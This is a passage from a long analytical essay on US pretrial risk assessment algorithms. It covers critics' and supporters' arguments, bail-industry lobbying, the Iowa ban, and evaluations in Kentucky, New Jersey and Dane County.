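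The advocates also objected to who made the decisions. Officials often write the local rules in private and can revise them without changing the formula. An early court rule in New Jersey let judges treat a high score as enough evidence to overcome the presumption of release, though the state has since changed it. In Yakima, Washington, the rules did not recommend release for many high scorers, even though state law did not allow courts to detain many of the people assessed. Pilar Weiss, who directs the Community Justice Exchange, told The Intercept (2020) that risk assessment in many places had become "a totally political, manipulated, secret process".

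As a remedy, the 2018 statement proposed a community advisory board with its own funding and staff. Its members would include people who had been through the system, crime survivors, public defenders, prosecutors and judges. Independent data scientists would help them turn their priorities into technical requirements.

### What "high risk" means

Someone has to decide how likely a bad outcome must be before a court calls a person high risk. Robinson and Koepke collected figures on how people in the highest risk group of each of three tools did after release. The last column of the table shows what would follow if a court detained everyone in that group.

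| Tool | Succeeded on release | Did not succeed | People detained unnecessarily for each failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment | 83.5% | 16.5% | 5.1 |
| PSA | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |
| COMPAS | 57.9% | 42.1% | 1.4 |

The table shows how loosely courts use the label "high risk." A federal defendant with that label was far more likely to succeed than one scored "high risk" with COMPAS. The table does not show which tool predicts best, because the studies covered different defendants. A statistician can calculate the last column but cannot say whether jailing five people unnecessarily is an acceptable way to prevent one failure. Robinson and Koepke call that a political and moral question, and they object to leaving it to the people who design the tools.

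They also say that, for all three tools, most people in the highest-risk group will not be rearrested. Their PSA figure comes from Kentucky, but in the data the developers used to build the tool, 55 percent of people with the highest new-arrest score were rearrested.

The label may also mislead the people who read it. Robinson and Koepke cite an experiment in which participants guessed that people labelled "moderate-high" risk reoffended at more than twice the true rate. The experiment was about sexually violent offenders, so the effect on bail judges could be larger or smaller. They also cite a 2018 poll by the Pew Charitable Trusts, in which at least two-thirds of Americans who saw the actual odds supported releasing people whom the tools often label moderate or high risk. The Pretrial Justice Institute likewise complained in its November 2020 paper that the tools label people "risky" even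 when their odds of success are high.

The 2018 statement suggested reporting the chance of success instead. A judge would read, for example, that people like the defendant had an 80 percent chance of attending all their hearings. This wording might make judges less fearful, but someone would still have to decide whether 80 percent is good enough.

### Zombie predictions

Even a well-designed tool can become outdated when a court reforms. In *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 law review article, Koepke and Robinson used the term "zombie predictions" for forecasts that rest on data from before a reform and so overstate the risk after it.

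Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants with the PSA's highest missed-court score, a 6. In the original data, 40 percent of people with this score missed court, so the court can expect about 400 to miss court. It then starts sending a text message before each hearing. Studies that Robinson and Koepke cite found that reminders can cut missed appearances by as much as a third. If they did so here, about 267 defendants would miss court, or 27 percent.

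With text message reminders, defendants who score 6 miss court at a rate below the 31 percent associated with a score of 4 in the original data. They still score 6 because the points come from their records, which a text message does not change. If the local rules require an electronic monitor at 6 and a phone call at 4, the court will put monitors on people who are now more likely to attend than the people it once thought needed only a phone call.

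The mistake matters most when a court considers detention. Under the Supreme Court's rulings, a judge may detain someone as dangerous only if no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. The judge therefore needs to know how much risk would remain after reminders, transport or supervision, but the score estimates the risk without any new help. Civil Rights Corps concluded in its *"Risk Assessment" Policy Statement* that the tools amount to "needs assessment", so that a high score is a reason to offer help, such as a ride to court.

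Officials can correct for this by validating the tool again with cases from after the reform, but they have to wait until enough of those cases have finished. An old tool does not always overstate risk. In Multnomah County and in two New Mexico districts, people with a score of 6 missed court more often than people with that score in the original data. Kentucky's high scorers, by contrast, were rearrested much less often than high scorers in the original data. Places differ for many reasons besides reform, so each court has to check whether its own predictions are too high.

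### Release by rule

When critics reject the tools, officials usually ask what should replace them. Robinson and Koepke describe a system in which the charge determines how a court handles each case:

- For broad categories such as misdemeanors, the police or jail would release people automatically, or police would issue a citation instead of making an arrest.
- For most other charges, the law would presume release without conditions. A judge who wanted a curfew or a monitor would have to hold a hearing, find that nothing milder would deal with a specific risk, and not charge the defendant for it.
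- For a short list of serious charges, a prosecutor could ask for detention. The defendant would have a lawyer, access to the evidence and the right to question witnesses. The prosecutor might have to show, for instance, a credible threat of violence or that the defendant would flee.

Courts would also send reminders to everyone they released, make hearings easy to reschedule, and offer transport and childcare. Robinson and Koepke wanted detention hearings to take a lot of work, so that prosecutors would have a reason to request few. They admitted that their plan, like any other, could have unintended results.

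If the 22-year-old's theft were a misdemeanor, he would go home automatically. If it were a felony, a judge might hold a hearing on whether to set conditions, but could not detain him before trial, assuming theft was not on the short list. The 30-year-old with no record who is accused of murder has the lowest possible PSA scores, but would probably face a detention hearing. So quite different people would be candidates for jail under the two systems.

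This system still involves prediction. Legislators who list the serious charges are guessing which defendants are dangerous, and a judge at a detention hearing must guess again. But the judge's guess concerns a particular threat that the defence can dispute, and far fewer people are subject to that guess.

Some critics were open to using a tool under certain conditions. Robinson and Koepke wrote that opponents might accept one as part of a reform package that was good on balance. In *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40* (2018), Upturn, The Leadership Conference, AI Now Institute and others said that a score could help identify people for immediate release or supportive services, but should never be used to justify detention. Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and nonprofits, accepted in its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal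 Justice System* (2019) that using the tools to release more people automatically might be reasonable, but opposed using them to detain anyone without an individual hearing.

### What supporters answered

Christopher Slobogin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, replied to such critics in his 2023 paper *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. He points out that judges predict risk with or without a tool and almost never have to explain how. Letting defendants tell their stories may not help them. One judge may treat a troubled background as a reason for leniency and another as a sign of danger, and judges may find middle-class defendants easier to understand.

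Slobogin cites figures for 2,298 people arrested in San Francisco:

| | PSA recommended detention | Probation department recommended detention | Judges detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 17% | 43% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 9% | 27% | 52% |
| White | 24% | 39% | 58% |

If judges had followed the PSA recommendations, they would have detained far fewer people in every group, and a smaller share of Black than of white defendants. This strongly counters the assumption that judges left to themselves will be more lenient or more equal. Slobogin also reports that releases in San Francisco rose from 29 to 61 percent after the PSA was introduced, though he does not explain how that fits with the table, in which judges detained more than half of every group. The table also supports the critics, because judges detained far more people than the PSA recommended. Robinson and Koepke would limit by law whom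 judges may detain, whereas judges can ignore a score.

Slobogin would make the score close to binding, so that a court could normally detain only people whom a validated tool rates as high risk. He expects jails to hold far fewer people under this rule, because in a study of Cook County, Illinois, the PSA rated only 7 percent of arrested people as high risk for missing court and 8 percent as high risk for violence. He and the critics both want detention to be rare, but the critics object most firmly to letting a score decide who is detained, as his plan would.

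His evidence on where to set the threshold also creates a problem for his plan. He cites a survey whose participants thought courts should not detain anyone with less than a 60 percent chance of reoffending. None of the highest-risk groups in Robinson and Koepke's figures reaches that level. In the PSA's highest group, which his plan would allow courts to detain, the failure rate was only 26 percent. He also suggests a lower standard, nearer the 40 to 50 percent certainty often associated with a lawful arrest, which the highest COMPAS group would just meet.

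Supporters also deny that tools get in the way of other reforms. Arnold Ventures' *Risk Assessments, When Paired with Appropriate Policies, Can Contribute Significantly* (2019) agrees that risk assessment "by itself is not the answer" and recommends combining it with policies that favour release. Reformers have proposed such combinations, including the Harris–Paul bill and the early versions of Senate Bill 10. These examples show that tools and stronger rights can go together, but legislators may drop the rights once prosecutors and police start bargaining, as they did in California.

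The objection hardest for the critics to answer is that refusing an imperfect law may leave cash bail in place. Slobogin thinks Americans fear crime too much to support abolishing pretrial detention. But Robinson and Koepke's plan keeps detention for a few serious charges, so his point does not fully answer them. New York is a closer test because its legislators ended cash bail for many charges without adopting a risk-based system. They retreated within months, after reports of rising crime. Slobogin calls this a repeal, though much of the law survived. Illinois has since abolished cash bail entirely, so New York's retreat was not inevitable.

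The California reformers who voted No gambled on getting a better law later, and most counties kept both cash bail and the tools. Whether they were right depends on how soon a better law was likely to come and how hard the rejected one would have been to amend, and studies of a tool's accuracy cannot answer either question.

### The groups that had endorsed the tools

The critics' account fits the California ACLU best. For more than a year, the group supported a bill that made the tools compulsory, and it withdrew its support when the terms of detention changed. Upturn, The Leadership Conference, AI Now Institute and others noted that many civil rights and community groups had also supported the earlier versions of the bill, which had stricter safeguards.

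The five defender organisations (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA) partly fit this view. Their 2017 endorsement, in NAPD's statement, already required a contested hearing, clear and convincing evidence for detention, and a quick appeal, and their 2019 revision kept all three. The terms they wanted from a pretrial system hardly changed, but they no longer believed that every fair system needs a risk tool. This change was real but limited, as they still credited the tools with "a critical role" in some places.

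The Pretrial Justice Institute fits this view worst. Its 2020 announcement said it had "always been committed to reducing the number of unconvicted people in jail", and that only its approach had evolved. That commitment may well have been constant, but it cannot explain the reversal, because the institute had spent years promoting the tools for the same purpose. The Appeal reported that it had kept supporting them as opposition grew. If it had objected only to the terms, it could have asked for better ones, as the defenders did, but it rejected all the tools.

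Almost everyone in this dispute, including Arnold Ventures, says they want fewer people in jail, so a group can claim its aim never changed whether it supports or opposes the tools. A better test is whether the group accepted a tool on some terms and refused it on others. The California ACLU did so publicly, within three weeks. The evidence on the national civil rights groups is more mixed. Their apparent support for the Harris–Paul bill suggests that they would accept the tools on some terms, but a year later they opposed adopting them even alongside an end to cash bail.

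## The view that publicity and organised interests turned opinion

A third explanation is that the tools lost support once they became publicly controversial. On this view, politicians had little to gain by defending them, bail companies stood to lose a lot from their use, and many organisations followed their allies. This explanation gives less weight to the reasons critics themselves gave, chiefly evidence of bias and the terms of reform.

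### Why a politician might drop a tool

In *When Politicization Stops Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, König and Wenzelburger (2021) studied three states that halted or heavily restricted pretrial tools. They concluded that politicisation, in which politicians publicly dispute a technical matter previously left to administrators, did more to stop the tools than the tools' technical properties or performance did. Once the tools reached high-level politics, people publicly linked them to secrecy, unfairness and danger, and it became "politically safer" to keep the existing system.

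Legislators who adopt risk scores stand to get more blame than credit. *The liberal dream of smart detention* (Wenzelburger and König, 2022) points out that if a court releases someone on the strength of a score and he kills somebody, opponents can attack the legislators who voted for the score. If the score sends a hundred harmless people home, hardly anyone hears about it. A killing by someone out on cash bail is less awkward for politicians, because few of them voted to create cash bail.

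Court staff seem to think about blame differently from politicians. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, found that the tools transformed local decisions by giving staff a statistical prediction where they had previously faced uncertainty. The chance to blame the algorithm for a bad outcome seemed to matter much less. This may partly explain why courts and pretrial agencies kept the tools while politicians backed away.

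The three states were probably Iowa, Idaho and Alaska. Wenzelburger and König cite the earlier study when they list those three and Utah as places that halted or repealed statewide tools, but Utah's repeal came only in early 2021. The study drew on theories of how issues reach the political agenda and used qualitative evidence, which can trace how a dispute unfolded and show that politics can stop a tool whatever its merits.

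These three cases cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose only states where a tool had run into trouble. If twenty states had public fights over their tools and seventeen kept them, the three cases would look the same. New Jersey's tool survived years of political argument. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a broader study, found that for most of the abandoned algorithms it examined, an organisation that built or used the algorithm chose to drop it. Public statements often gave the harm the algorithms did as a main reason.

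Wenzelburger and König later compared all 50 states from 2000 to 2020. A state was more likely to use a tool statewide if Democrats held both the governorship and the legislature. High public debt, high spending on police and prisons, and neighbouring states that used tools had larger effects than party. The study did not measure public controversy, so it does not test their earlier argument. But the party result suggests that resistance among politicians came more from Republicans, whereas the groups that changed their minds were mostly civil rights and defence organisations.

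### Iowa's unfinished trial

Polk County, which includes Des Moines, began using the PSA on 16 January 2018, according to the Iowa Judicial Branch's *Polk County Begins Pretrial Public Safety Assessment* (2018). Three more counties were to follow, and an official told Radio Iowa (*New assessment now being used to help with bond decisions in court*, 2018) that the plan was to go statewide. The Associated Press (2018) quoted both a public defender, who called the tool "a really positive change", and the owner of Kenny's Bail Bonds, who feared that more people would skip court.

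The Laura and John Arnold Foundation and two of the counties, Polk and Linn, had asked a Harvard Law School research group, the Access to Justice Lab, to test the tool. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. In Polk County, the judge saw the PSA report only if the defendant's booking number was even. The researchers planned to do this for two years and follow the cases for another two, since many take a year or more to finish.

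At the end of April 2018, the Iowa House voted 56 to 40 for a justice budget that banned the PSA in pretrial hearings. Gary Worthan, the Republican who had added the ban, worried about the release of people who commit major crimes and complained that legislators were "not privy to the computer program", according to Sostaric's *House Bill Would End Pretrial Risk Assessments for Iowa Defendants*. He also cited a Polk County defendant whose only supervision was a monthly check-in call, according to KSCJ's *Iowa House Votes Down Jail Release Program* (2018). Mary Wolfe, a Democrat, replied that people released under the PSA often had more supervision than people who simply paid a bondsman.

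Worthan admitted he had "talked to people in the bail bonds business", according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018). Bleeding Heartland is a partisan blog, and its author, Laura Belin, had lobbied the governor to save the pilot. But her longer account, *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*, relies largely on public records. They show that Lederman Bail Bonds, the largest bail company in the Midwest, had no Iowa lobbyists in earlier years and hired a team before the 2018 session. Doug Gross, a partner in the lobbyists' law firm, wrote two newspaper columns against the PSA without disclosing the connection to editors or readers.

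On 1 June, Governor Kim Reynolds, a Republican, vetoed the immediate ban but ordered state agencies to end the pilot on 31 December. She wrote that the legislature should consider authorising the tool if the data supported it. Her deadline made it impossible to collect good data because the lab needed four years' worth, as Iowa Public Radio noted in *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018). Jerry Evans, who helped oversee the programme in Polk County, told the station that more people were going home before trial and that he had seen no spike in violent crime. This was an early impression from someone with a stake in the programme.

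The foundation asked the lab for a report by December anyway. The table gives the lab's 95 percent confidence intervals for the difference between cases where the judge had a PSA report and cases where the judge did not.

| Outcome before the case ended | Polk County, with the PSA | Linn County, with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 0.2 to 5 percentage points higher | 5.6 lower to 2.5 higher |
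| New arrest for violence | 0.2 to 1.6 points higher | 2.5 lower to 0.8 higher |
| Missed court date | 0.5 lower to 1.8 higher | 0.9 lower to 2.6 higher |
| Days in jail | 0.1 to 4.5 fewer | 2.8 fewer to 8.3 more |

Either side could have quoted the Polk County figures. Defendants in the PSA group spent about two fewer days in jail, and police rearrested 20.5 percent of them, compared with 17.9 percent of the others. People who spend less time in jail also have more time in which to be rearrested. Griffin and colleagues refused to endorse the figures because only about half the cases had finished, and those were probably the simpler and less serious ones. They had also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance result more likely. They found "no credible evidence" that the PSA raised or lowered any of the four outcomes, and asked the state to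 let the trial finish.

Instead, Worthan put a new ban on the PSA in the 2019 justice budget, to last until the legislature specifically authorised the tool. He told the House that colleagues were "concerned with the transparency of the process", though the tool's nine factors were public. Republicans defeated an attempt to remove the ban, and Reynolds signed it. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, had wanted to keep the tool. Its state director, Drew Klein, told Bleeding Heartland that he and the governor's staff had looked for data to justify an extension, but that the Harvard study had not provided any. State leaders had cut the study's trial short, and the lack of results weakened the case for keeping the tool.

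Joshua Lederman, one of the brothers who run the bail company, gave $28,050 to Republican legislators in 2018, up from $1,100 the year before. Worthan received $1,000, though he had no Democratic opponent. Lederman also gave Reynolds's campaign $10,100 over about a year, but $7,500 came in September 2018, three months after she gave the pilot a reprieve. The records list only amounts, dates and recipients, so they cannot show why Lederman gave the money or whether it changed a vote.

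Iowa gives only limited support to König and Wenzelburger's claim about performance, because nobody knew whether the tool worked when politicians rejected it. The 2019 ban "drew little attention", so lobbying and ordinary Republican suspicion of releasing more people explain it better than fear of the public does. In the House debates that reporters covered, Worthan talked about danger and secrecy, while racial fairness was an argument for the PSA. The first House vote came three months before the civil rights groups' joint statement of July 2018. Iowa therefore shows how a tool can lose a legislature's support, but it does little to explain why reform groups changed their minds.

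### The bail industry's borrowed arguments

Insurance companies guarantee the bonds that bail agents sell and take part of the fee. A Reuters investigation published in Insurance Journal, *Bail Bond Insurance Industry Spends to Defend Profitable Business Against Critics* (2021), found that the insurers kept an average of 83 percent of their bail income after paying claims, compared with 33 percent for home and car insurance. Reuters valued the business at $15 billion a year, which is evidently the bail pledged rather than the fees, because even the largest insurer collected only $244 million in bail premiums in 2019.

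Six insurers had 76 percent of the commercial bail market, which makes it easier to organise a defence. *Corporate Manipulation of Commercial Bail Regulation*, a Columbia Law Review comment, argues that this concentration of lobbying power is a separate problem from abuses by local agents. Reuters found that insurers had spent $17 million to defeat proposals to weaken or abolish commercial bail, and that their spending had grown more than tenfold since 2010. Seven bail insurers belong to the American Bail Coalition, the trade group that led the campaign against California's Proposition 25.

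The coalition changed its message to suit the audience. In New York, a coalition employee managed a Facebook page called "Safer Communities", which ran advertisements calling the state's bail law "dangerous". The page did not disclose the connection. In California, the coalition's campaign told voters of colour that the algorithm would be more racially biased than the existing system. In one advertisement, Alice Huffman, the state NAACP president, asked for a No vote. According to state records, the campaign had paid her consulting company $200,000 that year. She resigned after the election, citing her health, and her successor said the organisation had opposed cash bail since 2017.

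Civil rights groups objected to this use of their arguments. In January 2018, the ACLU, Color of Change and JustLeadershipUSA had announced a campaign to end for-profit bail (Euronews, 2018). When the joint statement against risk tools came out that summer, the coalition's response implied that the groups were on its side. Smith corrected it in *Here's Our Stance on Pretrial Justice System Reform*, writing on behalf of the Leadership Conference's sister organisation: "When it comes to monetary bail, we take a position of abolition."

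The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal in February 2020 was even more useful to the industry, because the institute had been the tools' best-known advocate. Within weeks PBT, an association of Texas bail agents, published *Pretrial Justice Institute Reverses Course, Now Opposes Use of Risk Assessments*. In it, PBT asked why Texas was training judges "to use a tool which science says should not be used", although the institute's objection did not depend on the science. PBT quoted the institute's admission of a mistake but left out its continued opposition to secured money bail. PBT also added the news to *Studying the Risk Assessment Tool* (2020), its page for a pamphlet that already cited the 100 civil rights groups.

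Clayton, the coalition's director, appealed to the country's chief justices that August, citing the institute's reversal, Holder's warning and ProPublica's story. He compared using the tools to marking everyone from a high-crime postal area as risky, and wrote that this was "exactly how the algorithms work". Madeline Carter and Alison Shames, who direct the Arnold-funded initiative that distributes the PSA, pointed out in Law360 that the PSA does not use a person's address. They added that courts set bail 35 percent higher for Black men than for white men with the same charges and criminal histories, which Clayton had not mentioned.

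### How organisations follow one another

Cue-taking means forming a view on an unfamiliar issue by following a trusted group or leader. It can be sensible. A small bail fund, for example, may have two days to decide whether to sign a statement about risk scores and no statistician to ask. If the ACLU has signed, the staff can assume someone competent has checked the statement. Refusing is also riskier for a group that shares funders and campaigns with groups that have signed, since it may soon need their help.

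Cue-taking can produce a sudden shift even without new evidence about the tools. Suppose ten groups privately doubt the tools but dislike standing alone. The first will speak out unprompted, the second once one other group has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will end up speaking out. If the second group instead waited for two others, only the first would speak, even though the ten groups' opinions would be almost the same.

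It is harder to establish whether this happened. The joint statement is direct evidence of coordination, because more than 100 groups released the same text and Upturn's staff had helped develop it. But it does not show which signatories had already studied the subject and which relied on the others.

The influence of organised interests is easier to trace in Ohio. In January 2020 its Supreme Court voted 5 to 2 to drop a recommendation that all judges should have a risk tool. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* cites a local news site's report that the ACLU of Ohio persuaded the justices. Jocelyn Rosnick, the affiliate's policy director, referred to a March 2019 report in which the national ACLU came out against the tools. The position seems to have passed from the national office to the affiliate and then to the court, though Rosnick also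 gave arguments of her own, including the lack of robust studies showing that the tools improve on judges' decisions.

Wenzelburger and König note that the national ACLU recommended risk assessment instruments in 2011 as a way to reduce racially biased decisions, and changed its stance after reports that they might discriminate. If they are right, the ACLU, like the Pretrial Justice Institute, went from recommending such tools to opposing them, and evidence of bias may have played a larger part than the California affiliate's conduct suggests.

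Meghan Guevara, an executive partner at the Pretrial Justice Institute, told The Appeal that the institute's change of position "has been in process for the past two years", and that work with civil rights advocates had taught the staff that the data were "inherently racially biased". Allies clearly influenced the institute, but accepting allies' reasons is different from adopting a view because allies hold it. Guevara described persuasion, but few organisations would tell a reporter that they had simply followed their allies.

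The best testimony on the effect of publicity comes from Insha Rahman of the Vera Institute of Justice, which had developed one of the first pretrial tools in the 1960s. She told The Appeal that Vera "really started to sound the alarm" after ProPublica's story. But her colleague Jon Wool was still arguing in October 2017 that money bail was worse.

The idea that funders drove the shift is conjecture. The MacArthur Foundation commissioned Robinson and Koepke's brief against the tools, but no known grant required a group to oppose them. The grants that reporters traced suggest otherwise, since the Pretrial Justice Institute came to oppose its own funder's tool.

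The institute also tried to spread its new view, telling Simonite that it was already discussing how to drop the tools with officials who had taken its earlier advice. Yet in the same month, NAPSA (2020), the pretrial agencies' association, published new standards that recommended the tools and opposed money bail. NAPSA's members run the programmes that use the scores, and their allies are courts and counties, not civil rights groups, so if organisations were following cues, NAPSA was following different ones from the institute.

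Taking cues from others may also have helped create the earlier enthusiasm. Five national defender organisations signed a joint endorsement in 2017 that relied partly on the Arnold Foundation's own figures from Kentucky. The Harvard researcher Green (2018) quoted that endorsement as an example of a common assumption that technical safeguards could make the scores neutral.

### Money on both sides

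Human Rights Watch and the Media Mobilizing Project were already criticising the tools in 2017, which is a problem for the view that the bail industry turned reformers against them. The industry was also active by then, since Clayton wrote in 2020 that his coalition had been cautioning the chief justices for three years. But the reformers were trying to put the industry out of business and had little reason to take its advice. Huffman's consulting fee is the closest thing in the public record to a purchased change of position, and it concerned one leader of one state organisation.

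Clayton's financial interest is a good reason to check his arguments, but it does not show whether they are true. His claim about postal areas is false for the PSA. He also argued that supporters could not promise scientific neutrality and then reassure critics that judges may ignore the score. That is a fair objection to the early publicity for the tools, regardless of who makes it.

The same applies to the Arnold foundation, which paid for the development of the PSA, supported the institute that promoted it, and now funds the initiative that defends it. After Proposition 25 failed, PBT's *Current Status of Risk Assessments* accused John Arnold of acting out of self-interest, but offered no evidence that he stood to earn anything from the tool. The foundation did act differently from the bail industry in one respect, by asking for a randomised trial that could have shown its tool to be useless.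 In Iowa, a bail company lobbied against the programme that the trial depended on.

The bail industry had more influence over laws than over reformers' opinions. California's reformers could oppose Senate Bill 10, but bail companies paid to put it on the ballot. The Brennan Center notes, however, that the industry's lobbying does not always block reform in the long run. Illinois passed a law in 2021 to end cash bail altogether, though it had no bail companies of its own to fight because it had abolished commercial bail in 1963.

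## Whether the tools worked in court

Supporters expected risk scores to reduce jailing without increasing crime, and many hoped the scores would also narrow racial gaps. The dispute over error rates was about the scores themselves, and validation reports like California's measure only how well a score predicts. A tool could rank defendants correctly and still change nothing if judges ignore it or if the decision it informs makes little difference.

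### The promise from New York

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had helped prove that different kinds of fairness can conflict, also worked on an influential estimate of how much algorithms could improve bail decisions. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) built a machine-learning model from past cases in New York City and simulated a court that followed it. They estimated that the court could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

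"Crime" is a misleading word here. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study for officials, explains that the model predicted missed court dates. Outside felony cases, that was the only risk New York City's judges could legally consider.

The researchers could see how defendants behaved only if judges had released them. They dealt with this partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, who heard similar mixes of cases. They took the people whom lenient judges had released and used the model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a strict judge's. The model did better than the strict judges.

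The simulated court always followed the model and could only release people or jail them, whereas real judges can also set bail at any amount. The model was also much more complex than the PSA.

Other evidence suggests that New York's judges could improve. Rambachan, an economist at MIT, studied 758,027 of the city's pretrial decisions, according to Courthouse News, and found that at least 32 percent of the judges made decisions that didn't fit any consistent weighing of the risks. But judges who make mistakes still may not follow a formula's recommendations.

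### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

Kentucky had used some kind of formula since the 1970s, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), and made it mandatory in 2011. The state switched to the PSA two years later. Megan Stevenson, a law professor at George Mason University, used more than a million cases to measure the 2011 law's effects. In the first months, releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points, The Intercept reported, and by more among people rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the site.

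The abstract of Stevenson's paper, reproduced in the American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), reports that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released. Presumably many of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money and been released anyway.

Kentucky's law required judges to consider the score but allowed them to disagree with it. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded from evidence in Kentucky and Virginia that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. According to the American Constitution Society's summary of their work, the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to only 37 percent of the defendants whose scores supported it.

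### New Jersey changes everything at once

New Jersey's results look much better. In *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* (2019), Anderson, Redcross and colleagues studied about 1.8 million arrests from 2009 to 2017. They work with the research organisation MDRC, and Arnold Ventures paid for the study. They used the trend up to mid-2016 to project what each month of 2017 would have looked like without the new bail law, and compared that with what happened. The table gives their results for people arrested in July 2017.

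| First jail stay | Projected without the reform | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any time in jail | 3,445 | 3,573 | +3.7% (could be chance) |
| 3 days or more | 2,743 | 2,303 | −16.0% |
| 10 days or more | 1,804 | 1,150 | −36.2% |
| 30 days or more | 1,106 | 744 | −32.8% |

About as many people went to jail as before, but many of them left much sooner. The data covered only the first 30 days after arrest, so they cannot show whether people held without bail stayed for months.

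It is also impossible to tell how much of this the PSA achieved, because the same law almost abolished money bail, which judges set as a first condition only three times in 2017. The law authorised preventive detention, created a monitoring programme and set deadlines for trials. Defendants had waited an average of 5.7 days in jail for their first hearing, where judges rarely changed the bail. After the law took effect, they waited 1.2 days for a hearing that decided their release. This change alone could have shortened many jail stays.

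Police also made 12.5 percent fewer arrests than projected that July. Newark was cutting back on stop-and-frisk searches around the same time, but the results were similar when the researchers excluded the surrounding county.

A high score could also lead to jail. At first, the attorney general's guidelines let police seek a warrant, which meant jail until the first hearing, for anyone who scored 4 or more for risk of missing court or of a new arrest. In May 2017, the attorney general lowered the threshold to 3, which didn't require changing the formula. Human Rights Watch warned about this kind of adjustment two months later.

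A better-known figure is the 43.9 percent drop in New Jersey's pretrial jail population. Filter's *Working as Intended* measures that drop from the end of 2015, so some of it may have happened in the year before the law took effect.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which the Arnold Foundation had advertised in 2015, poses a similar problem. MDRC evaluated the county's reform in a companion report by Redcross, Henderson and colleagues (2019). According to Arnold Ventures, the study covered more than 60,000 people's cases and found less money bail and more release on recognizance. But the county trained its judges and changed its policies when it introduced the PSA, and MDRC notes that the county was already using another risk tool. The study therefore compares the PSA and the new policies with the earlier tool and policies.

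Jailing fell most clearly in New Jersey, where the law took away money bail, the judges' usual way of keeping people in jail. In Lucas County, Ohio, by contrast, detention rose after the court adopted a tool, according to an opinion piece in The Hill on the Harris–Paul bill. This difference fits the critics' view that release rules matter more than scores, but comparing a few places that differ in many ways cannot prove it.

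### The randomised trial in Dane County

Politicians cut short the Harvard lab's trial in Iowa, but the lab finished one in Dane County, Wisconsin. Staff calculated the PSA for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that, as in Iowa, the court saw the PSA report only in even-numbered cases. A clerk assigned the case numbers in order and prosecutors could not manipulate them, so chance decided which defendants' reports the court saw.

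At the first hearing, a court commissioner chose between a signature bond, which is a written promise to return, and cash bail. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that commissioners who had the PSA report moved modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, 55 percent got cash bail when the commissioner had the report, compared with 42 percent when he did not.

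These decisions had no detectable effect on what happened next. Police rearrested 28 percent of defendants in cases with a report and 27 percent in cases without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

One of their two tentative explanations was that the PSA did not sort people well in Dane County, because people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. But this comparison leaves out anyone who stayed in jail throughout. If the court held the least reliable high scorers, or supervised the others more closely, the scores would look less informative than they were. In Multnomah County and New Mexico, missed hearings did rise with the score.

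The other explanation was that bail itself hardly affects behaviour. The researchers estimated that only about 5 percent of defendants would get into trouble or miss court on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The rest would behave the same way under either. If so, even a perfect forecast could do little good, because the choice it informs makes little difference. That would also be an argument against cash bail, whether or not judges use a forecast to set it.

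### Counting mistakes nobody can see

When a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done without it, so mistakes cannot be counted directly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed how a randomised trial can still measure whether the risk assessment report reduced them.

Some share of defendants, *s*, would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Cases were assigned to the two groups at random, so *s* should be about the same in both. The share given cash bail needlessly is *s* minus the share who got a signature bond and stayed out of trouble. Nobody knows *s*, but it cancels out when one group's share of needless cash bail is subtracted from the other's.

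In Imai and colleagues' first-year counts, 503 of 948 defendants (53.1 percent) got a signature bond and had no new arrest with the report, compared with 494 of 943 (52.4 percent) without it. So needless cash bail was about 0.7 percentage points less common with the report. The opposite mistake, giving a signature bond to someone who is later rearrested, can be counted directly. It happened in 21.3 percent of cases with the report and 22.4 percent without it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

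Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the court had always followed the tool's recommendations, it would have made significantly more mistakes about missed court dates and violence than the human decision-makers did, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who didn't need it. A large language model also did worse than the humans.

This is nearly the opposite of the New York result. One reason is that Dane County's local rules were strict, recommending cash bail for about 36 percent of defendants, while the court imposed it on 25 percent when deciding without the report. The calculation also counts needless cash bail and needless release as equally bad. Someone who thought a new crime much worse than an unnecessary night in jail would judge the recommendations more favorably.

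The trial covered one county and a few decision-makers, so its results might not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reran the Dane County data with simulated judges who responded to the scores in different ways, to see how much the estimated effect depends on their behaviour. Judges who see a report in every case might rely on it more over time, or stop reading it.

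### When judges follow the score

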